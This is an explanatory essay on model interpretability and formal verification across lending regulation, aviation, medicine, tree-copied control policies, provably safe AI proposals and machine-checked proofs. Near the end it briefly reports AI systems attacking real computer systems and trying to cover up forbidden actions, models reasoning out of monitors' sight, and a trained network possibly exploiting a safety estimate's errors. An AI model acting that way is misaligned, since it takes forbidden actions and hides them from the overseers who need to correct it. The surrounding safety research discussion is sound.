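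The question is still open. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that fair-housing advocates have challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington, and that two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts need not accept the CFPB's reading, and that New York and Illinois still allow disparate-impact claims over credit. Such claims also remain possible for home loans under the federal Fair Housing Act.

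A proof that a model is insensitive to a protected feature helps mainly against an accusation of direct use. The CFPB's 2026 rule adds little to the value of such proofs. Direct use is the kind of discrimination that the CFPB still recognises, but a lender can usually get the same guarantee by deleting the protected column. The rule also still forbids lenders from using neutral-looking criteria as proxies with the intention of disadvantaging a group. A verifier can establish that an applicant's postcode changes decisions, but not why someone included it.

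Age is an exception, because ECOA lets lenders score it under certain conditions. The scoring system must be statistically sound, and it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or over. The law doesn't require a formal proof of this, but a lender could have a verifier check that replacing the age of any applicant aged 62 or over with a younger one never raises the score. In an EBM without pairwise terms, anyone could check this from the age curve. Checking a 500-tree ensemble would take a search over pairs of applicants, of the kind SViM carries out.

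A proof of insensitivity does not rule out disparate impact, as Amsterdam's Smart Check showed. Under the old test, searching for alternatives helped a lender. Suppose two models have the same AUC and both approve 60% of men, but one approves 45% of women and the other 52%. A plaintiff could have pointed to the second model as a less discriminatory way to meet the same need. If Rudin is right that many models can be about equally accurate, such alternatives may often exist. Outside home lending, the 2026 rule removes most of the federal incentive to look for them, although a lender in New York still has reason to.

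### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The Act doesn't restrict these uses to a particular kind of learned model. It doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people, such as a hand-written checklist.

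Three of the Act's duties bear most directly on the choice of model:

- Developers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly.
- They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions.
- They must test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance.

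A readable model makes the transparency duty easier to meet, but the Act does not require users to be able to follow the whole calculation. Robustness in the Act is also broader than the local robustness that verifiers check, because it covers errors and faults in the system and its surroundings, such as a broken data feed, as well as deliberately manipulated inputs. A proof about small changes to an applicant's figures could be part of the evidence, but the Act's reference to probabilistic thresholds suggests that lawmakers mainly had statistical testing in mind.

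The value of a proof may depend on technical standards meant to turn these general duties into specific procedures. According to Freshfields, the standards were not going to be ready by the original deadline of August 2026. In July 2026 the EU therefore postponed the duties for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how lawmakers chose a fixed date over the European Commission's proposal to link the start to the standards' readiness. Until December 2027, a European lender gains little under the Act itself from a readable or verified model, apart from a head start on compliance.

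The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed system significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on it before December 2027.

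### A refused phone contract

European applicants already have a similar right under data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She brought a case, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the quoted phrase means.

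The court held that the applicant must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

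This weakens the legal case for readable models, because a lender could explain a refusal by any model in the way the court suggested. In the loan example, the lender could rerun the model, whether it is a network or a tree ensemble, and tell the applicant that a contract length of 10 instead of 9 would have led to approval. But printing all the curves of an EBM might not satisfy the court if the applicant could not understand them.

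The ruling also supports part of Rudin's argument, because it requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A post-hoc explanation that is accurate for most decisions could fall short if it misdescribes the one in question. A lender with a readable model can check its explanation against the model's calculation. A lender with an opaque model must at least run the model to confirm that the change named in the explanation would have reversed the decision. Even then, the explanation may leave out most of what affected the decision.

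Lenders can't necessarily avoid the duty by buying scores from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A newer EU directive on consumer credit adds a right to a human review and a clear explanation when a lender assesses applicants automatically. It requires member states to apply these rules in national law from 20 November 2026.

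### Models that set a bank's capital

Some large European banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A lower predicted default rate usually means less capital, so a bank can profit from a model that underestimates defaults. Under EU law, banks therefore need supervisors' approval to use these models, and the estimates must be "plausible and intuitive" and include a margin for error.

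The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain machine-learning models adequately and to show that better performance justifies the extra complexity. The European Banking Authority gave similar advice in 2023, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority lets banks treat poor explainability as a form of complexity when they rank models by risk. These texts come closest to favouring simple models. A bank using a foundation model, for instance, would have to argue that the model's small lead in AUC justifies the complexity and that the bank has controlled the model's tendency to predict too few defaults.

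A proof of monotonicity or the curves of an EBM could help show that a model's estimates are intuitive. Banks also need approval for material changes to these models. This requirement could be awkward for a tabular foundation model, whose decision rule changes with its table of past loans, but not for a trained ensemble or a conventional neural network.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Formal proof is more established in aviation. Engineers develop airborne software under the DO-178C standard, which requires more checking when a failure would be more dangerous. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal proofs in place of some tests. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had this kind of recognition in mind when they argued for trees in safety-critical software.

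The standard was designed for conventional software, in which engineers can trace code back to written requirements. They can't do that for a single weight in a network or a single learned threshold in a tree. In 2023, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace therefore studied how formal methods could support the approval of learned models, using the example of a neural network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component. Regulators have thus been willing to consider proofs for networks even in aviation, where proofs count most.

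Medical regulators rely more on evidence of performance. In the United States, the maker of a new device usually has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over 1,000 devices that use AI. Most analyse medical images, for which neural networks are standard. Under the EU's AI Act, further duties for medical devices will apply from August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

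US law does reward readability in one important case. Some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if it doesn't analyse images or signals from instruments, and if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on them. A pneumonia score that fits on an index card could meet the review condition far more easily than a neural network or 500 trees, and its maker would then avoid the device rules. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can review a recommendation will catch its mistakes, which the apartment experiments give some reason to doubt.

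### Whether the rules favour simple models

The table gives the answers to the four questions for each set of rules.

| Rules | Name a model type? | Require proof of a property? | Require reasons for a decision? | Require testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, for US banks | No, but complexity adds to risk | No | No | Expected, but not enforceable in itself |
| US credit law | No | No, though an elderly applicant's age must not count against them | Yes, the principal factors | Yes, for systems that score age |
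| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | No | Yes, the main elements of the decision | Yes |
| EU data protection law | No | No | Yes, for automated decisions | No specific duty |
| EU rules on capital models | Extra expectations for machine learning in general | No | No | Yes |
| Aviation software standards | No | No, but proofs can replace some tests | No | Yes |
| US medical device law | No | No | No, but reviewable advice may be exempt | Usually |

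Some bankers have long believed that supervisors favour simple models in practice, whatever the written rules say. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports worries that closer scrutiny would discourage promising methods that are hard to explain. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, complained in *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) that supervisors interpreted the earlier guidance on model risk inconsistently. A bank that cannot predict what an examiner will accept may choose logistic regression simply because examiners have seen it many times. A neutral rule can also push banks towards simple models if complying takes six weeks for a simple model and six months for a complex one.

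The evidence for this comes mostly from banks describing their own regulators, and banks have an interest in lighter rules. Better evidence would be records of how often supervisors rejected models of each kind, how long approval took, and whether the rejected models had other faults. A supervisor who asks more questions about a complex model may also be responding to a real risk rather than showing bias.

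The texts better support the view that the rules are neutral. Regulation B allows various methods of finding reasons, the Court of Justice was open to explanations that work for any model, and SR 26-2 allows comparison with other models as evidence. The FDA's record shows that opaque models can pass a demanding approval process when their makers have evidence of performance. Recent changes in the United States have also reduced the pressure to use simple models. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes the old guidance as aimed at the danger of bad models and SR 26-2 as also recognising the risk of not using models.

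The most plausible reading is that the rules don't formally favor any type of model but make complex ones somewhat harder to justify, especially for capital models in Europe. This applies to large tree ensembles as well as networks. A bank that replaces a network with 500 boosted trees still has to validate a complex model and still needs a separate method to find its reasons for refusals, even if that method runs faster. To make justification much easier, the bank would have to choose a simpler model, such as an EBM or a short scorecard.

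## Whether the lesson carries over to images, language and frontier AI

The case for choosing trees over neural networks depends on three conditions that tables of facts about people often meet:

1. Each input has a meaning of its own. An income of 30 means the same thing in every row.
2. People can write the properties they want in terms of those inputs, such as "a higher income never lowers the score".
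3. A model that people can read or verify is nearly as accurate as the best alternative.

Machines controlled using a few sensors often meet these conditions, but photographs, text and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly don't. Checking what a system produces is the practice that carries over to frontier AI.

| Domain | Does each input mean something alone? | Can people write the property they want? | Does a checkable model come close? |
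|---|---|---|---|
| Tables about people | Yes | Often | Usually |
| Photographs | No | Only for small changes to a known image | Partly readable networks do |
| Control with a few sensors | Yes | Yes, given a model of the surroundings | Often, on small problems |
| Text | Partly | Only in terms of chosen words or extracted facts | On some classification tasks |
| Frontier AI | No | Rarely for its behaviour, often for code and proofs it writes | No |

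### Photographs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. The number at a given position may describe a coat in one photograph and the road in the next. If the camera turns slightly, nearly all the numbers change although the scene is the same. In a loan table, the income column holds income for every applicant.

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its network never misses a pedestrian. It would have to show that for every image x, if x contains a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian". A verifier can handle the condition on f(x), but it also needs "x contains a pedestrian" written as a condition on 150,528 pixel values, and nobody knows how to write that. A formula that correctly identified every image with a pedestrian would already be the perfect detector the carmaker is trying to build.

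Verifiers therefore mostly prove local robustness for images, for example that the answer stays the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. This protects against faint noise and some deliberate attacks. But a pedestrian who takes one step to the left can change thousands of pixels by 100 levels or more, far more than the proof covers. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a network that misses the pedestrian in the original photograph still passes if it misses the pedestrian in every image within the 2-level limit.

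The carmaker could use a second network to define which images contain pedestrians. A proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both might overlook people in wheelchairs. The carmaker could instead use a program that draws street scenes from a few numbers, such as the pedestrian's distance, height and coat colour. Those inputs have meanings, so the carmaker could try to prove that the network detects every pedestrian between 5 and 50 metres away. The proof would cover only the drawn scenes, so its value on the road would depend on how closely they match what a real camera records.

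Trees are a poor fit for photographs because each split compares a single pixel with a threshold. The tree ensembles that recognised handwritten digits in the verification experiments had an easier task, since the digits are centred and about the same size. Networks for photographs test for the same pattern at every position, which an ordinary tree cannot do.

Some image networks are partly readable, including prototype networks, which Rudin presents as interpretable. The best-known is ProtoPNet, from 2019. When trained on bird photographs, it learns ten prototypes per species, each corresponding to a patch of a training photograph. It measures how closely the best-matching part of a new photograph resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for each species. For example, a wing patch with a similarity of 6 and a weight of 1.2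 and a head patch with a similarity of 4 and a weight of 1.1 together add 7.2 + 4.4 = 11.6 points to a species' score.

On 200 species of birds, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary networks. Making the model readable reduced accuracy only slightly here, but only its last step is readable. A deep network first converts each image patch into a list of numbers, and two patches count as similar if their lists are close. A user can see that one wing matched another, but not whether the match came from the stripes, the colour or the leaves in the background. The design also does not make it easier to prove that the network never misses a bird.

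### Policies copied into trees

A model that controls a machine, called a policy, repeatedly chooses an action, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Researchers often train policies by trial and error, which suits neural networks because training can adjust their weights in small steps. Trees are much harder to train this way. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) found that an existing method for trees could not even learn to balance a pole on a moving cart.

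Their method, VIPER, trains a network first and then copies its policy into a single decision tree. This work produced the Pong-playing tree that a solver verified within seconds. The simplest way to copy a policy is to train the tree on records of what the network does, but such a tree may choose badly after a mistake of its own, because its training data cover only situations that the network reaches. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes, VIPER runs the current tree, collects the situations it reaches and looks up what the network would do in each. It adds these cases to the training data and trains a new tree. After repeating this process, it keeps the best tree.

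VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the choice of action matters. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's estimate of the value of acting well in situation s minus its estimate for the worst available action. These values might be 90 and −10 at the edge of a cliff, for a weight of 100, but 90 and 89 on open ground, for a weight of 1. The tree therefore uses more of its splits near the cliff. Bastani and colleagues report trees about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER, an older copying method without these weights.

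*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER grows trees with too many nodes for a person to work through, although a program can always list the rules that led to an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that smaller trees can perform as well. VIPER is therefore better evidence that trees allow proofs than that people can read them.

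In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) extend this work to ensembles and compare them directly with neural networks. Their tasks include stacking blocks, delivering packages, storing aircraft parts for Airbus and steering a small robot. They trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees, with depths of 4 to 15, to imitate neural policies. The ensembles nearly always chose the same action as the network, except in the Airbus problem, where the network was sometimes difficult to imitate.

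The researchers then tried to prove that no sequence of actions leads from an allowed starting point to an unsafe state, such as the robot hitting a wall. There can be infinitely many states, so their method sorts them into groups. Suppose a robot starts 5.5 metres from a wall, moves forward one metre at a time and turns away once it is less than 1.5 metres from the wall. The groups could be "at least 2 metres away", "less than 2 metres away" and "in the wall". A robot in the middle group moves forward only if it is at least 1.5 metres away, so it ends the step at least half a metre from the wall. No step leads into the wall, which proves the policy safe.

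If the robot turned only at 0.8 metres, the method would find a possible collision, because a robot 0.9 metres from the wall would drive into it. But this robot stops only at 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 metres, so the collision is a false alarm caused by grouping states too coarsely. The method then divides the groups more finely and tries again.

For each possible step between groups, a solver has to determine whether the policy would ever take it. Jain and colleagues used Veritas for the trees and a specialised solver for the networks. Veritas can only restrict each variable to a range, so it cannot directly express a condition such as y − x = 3. They worked around this by adding trees that subtract a very large amount from an action's score whenever the condition fails. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, so this works only when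 the condition links few variables.

Verification was faster for the tree ensembles in all but one comparison, often by orders of magnitude. Solvers proved some ensembles safe in seconds, but after 12 hours they still had not determined whether the networks those ensembles imitated were safe. This is stronger evidence than any available for lending that trees are easier to verify, because both kinds of model did the same task about equally well and the solvers ran on the same type of processor. But the ensembles were small, and the researchers suggest only that trees often offer a better tradeoff on problems where full verification is realistic.

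The proofs also depend on a description of how the machine moves. For the robot, Jain and colleagues allowed every outcome that could happen and some that could not. A proof of safety therefore still holds for the environment they modelled, but the analysis may report collisions that could not happen. One of the robot's neural policies was unsafe, yet the trees that imitated it were safe because they turned at the last step instead of driving into the wall, which the researchers call a coincidence. The proof applies only to the trees, and the original network is still unsafe to use.

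### Trees on top of a language model

A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but the words around it can reverse its meaning. For example, "chest pain" should raise the urgency of a hospital note, unless the note says "no chest pain". There are two main ways to combine a language model with something simpler that people can check, and they leave different parts unchecked.

Caruana and colleagues published a method, Aug-GAM, that uses a language model only during training. The language model turns each word or short phrase into a list of numbers, and training fits one linear formula to these lists. Each phrase then has a fixed weight, and a text's score is the sum of its phrases' weights, so the user can save the weights in a table and stop using the language model. On some classification tasks, Aug-GAM did better than GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021 that is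 much weaker than current ones. People can read every weight, but adding fixed weights can't account for how "resolved after antacids" in the fourth sentence changes the importance of "chest pain" in the first.

A hospital could instead have a language model read each new note and answer a fixed list of questions. Suppose a note reads: "Denies chest pain. Short of breath since Tuesday. Father had a heart attack at 50." The language model should answer no to chest pain, yes to breathlessness and yes to family history. An EBM then turns the answers into an urgency score. The hospital can read the EBM's curves and prove that chest pain never lowers the score.

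That proof does not cover the language model's step from the note to the answers. If the language model wrongly records chest pain, the EBM works exactly as proved and still gives the patient the wrong score. With eight questions and 98% accuracy on each, about 15% of notes would contain at least one wrong answer if the errors were independent. Staff can compare the answers with the note, which is easier than judging a network's unexplained score, but they would have to do it for every patient.

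It is also harder to guarantee that text-based scores ignore a protected feature. A lender can delete a column for sex, but names, pronouns and medical history reveal a patient's sex throughout a note. The language model might describe the same pain as severe in a man and moderate in a woman. If the EBM uses severity but not sex, a verifier would find the EBM insensitive to sex, even though the whole system's scores depend on it. The hospital could look for this by swapping names and pronouns in real notes and comparing the scores, much as reporters changed one column at a time in Rotterdam's data. That would test only those notes, whereas a proof would need a condition that covers every way of writing a note.

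Tree ensembles can classify or score text, but none comes close to a language model at writing answers, summaries or software.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) nevertheless want mathematical guarantees for the most powerful AI systems. *Provably safe systems* proposes something like VIPER on a vast scale, in which neural networks would discover useful algorithms and AI tools would turn them into ordinary code with a proof that it is safe. They expect that powerful deployed systems would "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They argue that replacing the networks should not reduce performance, because networks are better than other programs at learning algorithms but not at running them.

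Their plan also includes hardware that won't operate without a valid proof. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and then release it from drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so any one of them could stop the attack.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that extracted Python code from a neural network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw. Tegmark called this a toy example. Its specification fits on one line because everyone agrees on what addition is, but no one has such a definition of good medical advice.

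Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof is enough. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful adversary may find it. That is correct when no proof exists, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. A large tree ensemble may satisfy a property even though no one has enough computing power to check every combination of leaves.

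In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and do not require anyone to understand how the AI works. In their approach, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts what an AI's output would cause, and a verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

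Guarantees about a decision's real-world effects require a world model. In lending, for example, a tree verifier can check that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, because that property concerns only the model's inputs and outputs. But whether a loan will bankrupt the borrower also depends on jobs, interest rates and illness. Someone must model those factors before anyone can prove that the loan won't bankrupt the borrower, or even bound the probability that it will.

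Both the specification and the world model can vary in strength. At the weak end, a black-box AI decides what a specification in ordinary language means, or a trained simulator that nobody can interpret serves as the world model. At the strong end, the specification would cover everything people want in every context, and the world model would follow provably from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write specifications for robots and other systems with well-defined tasks, but admit that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid this difficulty, but someone would then have to extract its beliefs reliably.

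### The objection that the world cannot be specified

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The proof ruled out certain bugs in the code, but it couldn't rule out a short circuit or guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

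Proving safety is even harder in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed initial measurements of the body. Even then, someone would have to inspect the DNA synthesiser to make sure it was the machine described in the proof. A person using a chatbot over the internet could not make the equivalent check, because they cannot tell from outside which system is answering.

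Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, noting that the function of much human RNA is unknown. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes efforts to have AI write verified software but does not consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

One reply to Dickson is that the proposals include narrower questions. A manufacturer could try to prove that a synthesiser never makes a sequence that matches a known pathogen on a list or differs from one by only a few letters. This property concerns the synthesiser's inputs and outputs, so checking it doesn't require simulating a body. A synthesiser with this property would not make smallpox if smallpox were on the list, but it could still make a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to include.

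In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems so that their safety is easy to prove. Large-spread tree ensembles apply the same idea on a small scale. Omohundro focuses on protecting infrastructure, for example by proving that software does not leak secret keys. Another commenter accepts that such proofs are within reach, but thinks it is much harder to prove that a program does no harm elsewhere. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need to describe every system the program could affect.

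Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the worry that the world is too complex to model by proposing to include the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps should hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly for a system that acts for a long time. Someone also has to justify the value of ε for situations that have never occurred before.

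Proponents of verifying AI against a world model also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret. The proponents' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but the assumptions could still be false.

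Events since then support both sides on different points. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but thought the main obstacles were modelling the world and specifying harm. AI's progress in mathematics does not remove those obstacles, because it relied on mathematicians having stated exactly what counts as a proof, and nobody has stated exactly what counts as harmful advice.

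### Proofs based on how a network works

Researchers can also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to shorten a proof about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this approach, called compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher minimum with less computation.

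Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Each had about 8,300 parameters and learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers could run the networks on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

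The researchers also worked out how the networks find the largest of the four numbers. A network gives each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, then copies the number with the most weight. Between 40 and 41, for example, 41 gets about 77% of their combined weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This let the researchers check only sequences with at most three different numbers and still get a valid minimum for all the others.

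| Method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the main parts of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof further | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three rows, and only the accuracy that the researchers could guarantee changed. The guarantee weakens mostly because of small leftovers in the network that the explanation treats as noise. Suppose ten leftovers each move a score up or down by 0.3, and the network gives a wrong answer only if together they lower it by more than 2. If their directions are random, this happens about 1% of the time. But a proof that cannot rule out all ten pointing down must allow for a drop of 3, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer. With cruder limits on the leftovers, some of Gross and colleagues' proofs guaranteed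 an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

A larger network has more places for such leftovers to build up. The task, picking the largest of four numbers, was also unusually easy to specify. Compact proofs have shown that understanding a network can make a proof about it millions of times shorter. However, the networks studied were millions of times smaller than frontier models.

Research on complete explanations has lost some of its strongest support. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work that should produce results within 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and more urgent problems had appeared. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden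 actions, and investigators needed to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text can miss more.

Lindsey's team had more success translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a translation can reveal a bad intention that the model never wrote down, but like other post-hoc explanations, it may not match what the network computes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

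Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn large networks into verified code relies on complete explanations, which two of the leading teams no longer make their main goal. These changes do not prove that complete explanations are impossible, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the work eventually.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, aims to estimate a network's probability of catastrophic failure rather than prove that the network is safe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to base this estimate on the structure that the network acquires during training. Developers would then train the network to reduce the estimate. Ordinary tests can easily miss rare failures. If one input in ten million causes a disaster, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of finding none. An estimate based on the network's structure might reveal the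 danger without an example of it. The plan is still at the research stage, and a network trained to lower an imperfect estimate might learn to exploit the estimate's errors.

### Checking the output

A person can check a sum without knowing how someone else's brain worked it out, and the same is true of a formal proof. Each step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program can confirm this. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for one proof language that takes only 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof can require great skill or enormous computation, but the checker accepts a valid one whether a person or a machine wrote it.

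AI systems demonstrated this in late 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. The proofs settle a question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, and both come with versions for the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that on 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology, with its main result also proved in Lean. Outsiders can check that proof even though they cannot run, read or verify the model.

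This approach applies the three conditions to a model's output rather than to the model itself. The model's inputs can therefore be pixels or words, nobody has to specify its behaviour in general, and it can be as large and accurate as its developers can make it. When the output is code, each line has a definite meaning, and people can often state exactly what the program should do.

A lender could already ask a frontier model to write a faster version of its loan software, together with a proof that both versions give the same decision for every application. Or it could ask the model to design a scoring system from past loans and deliver it as an EBM or a moderate-sized tree ensemble. The lender would then check the EBM's curves or run a verifier such as SViM on the ensemble, and could reject the scoring system if a higher income ever lowered the score. For any property the verifier covers,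 the lender would not have to trust that the frontier model followed its instructions.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they want. A proof that two programs always agree does not help if the original program was unfair. The lender also has to use the exact version that passed verification, since a later change by the AI could break the property.

Many AI outputs have no precise statement of correctness to prove. A doctor can compare an AI's summary with the patient's records, but no automated checker can confirm that it includes everything important. An AI agent that negotiates a contract or runs a laboratory takes a series of actions whose effects depend on other people. Developers can verify a hard limit on such an agent, such as preventing its software from making payments above €1,000 without approval. They still need testing and human judgement to assess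 whether the payments it makes within that limit are wise.
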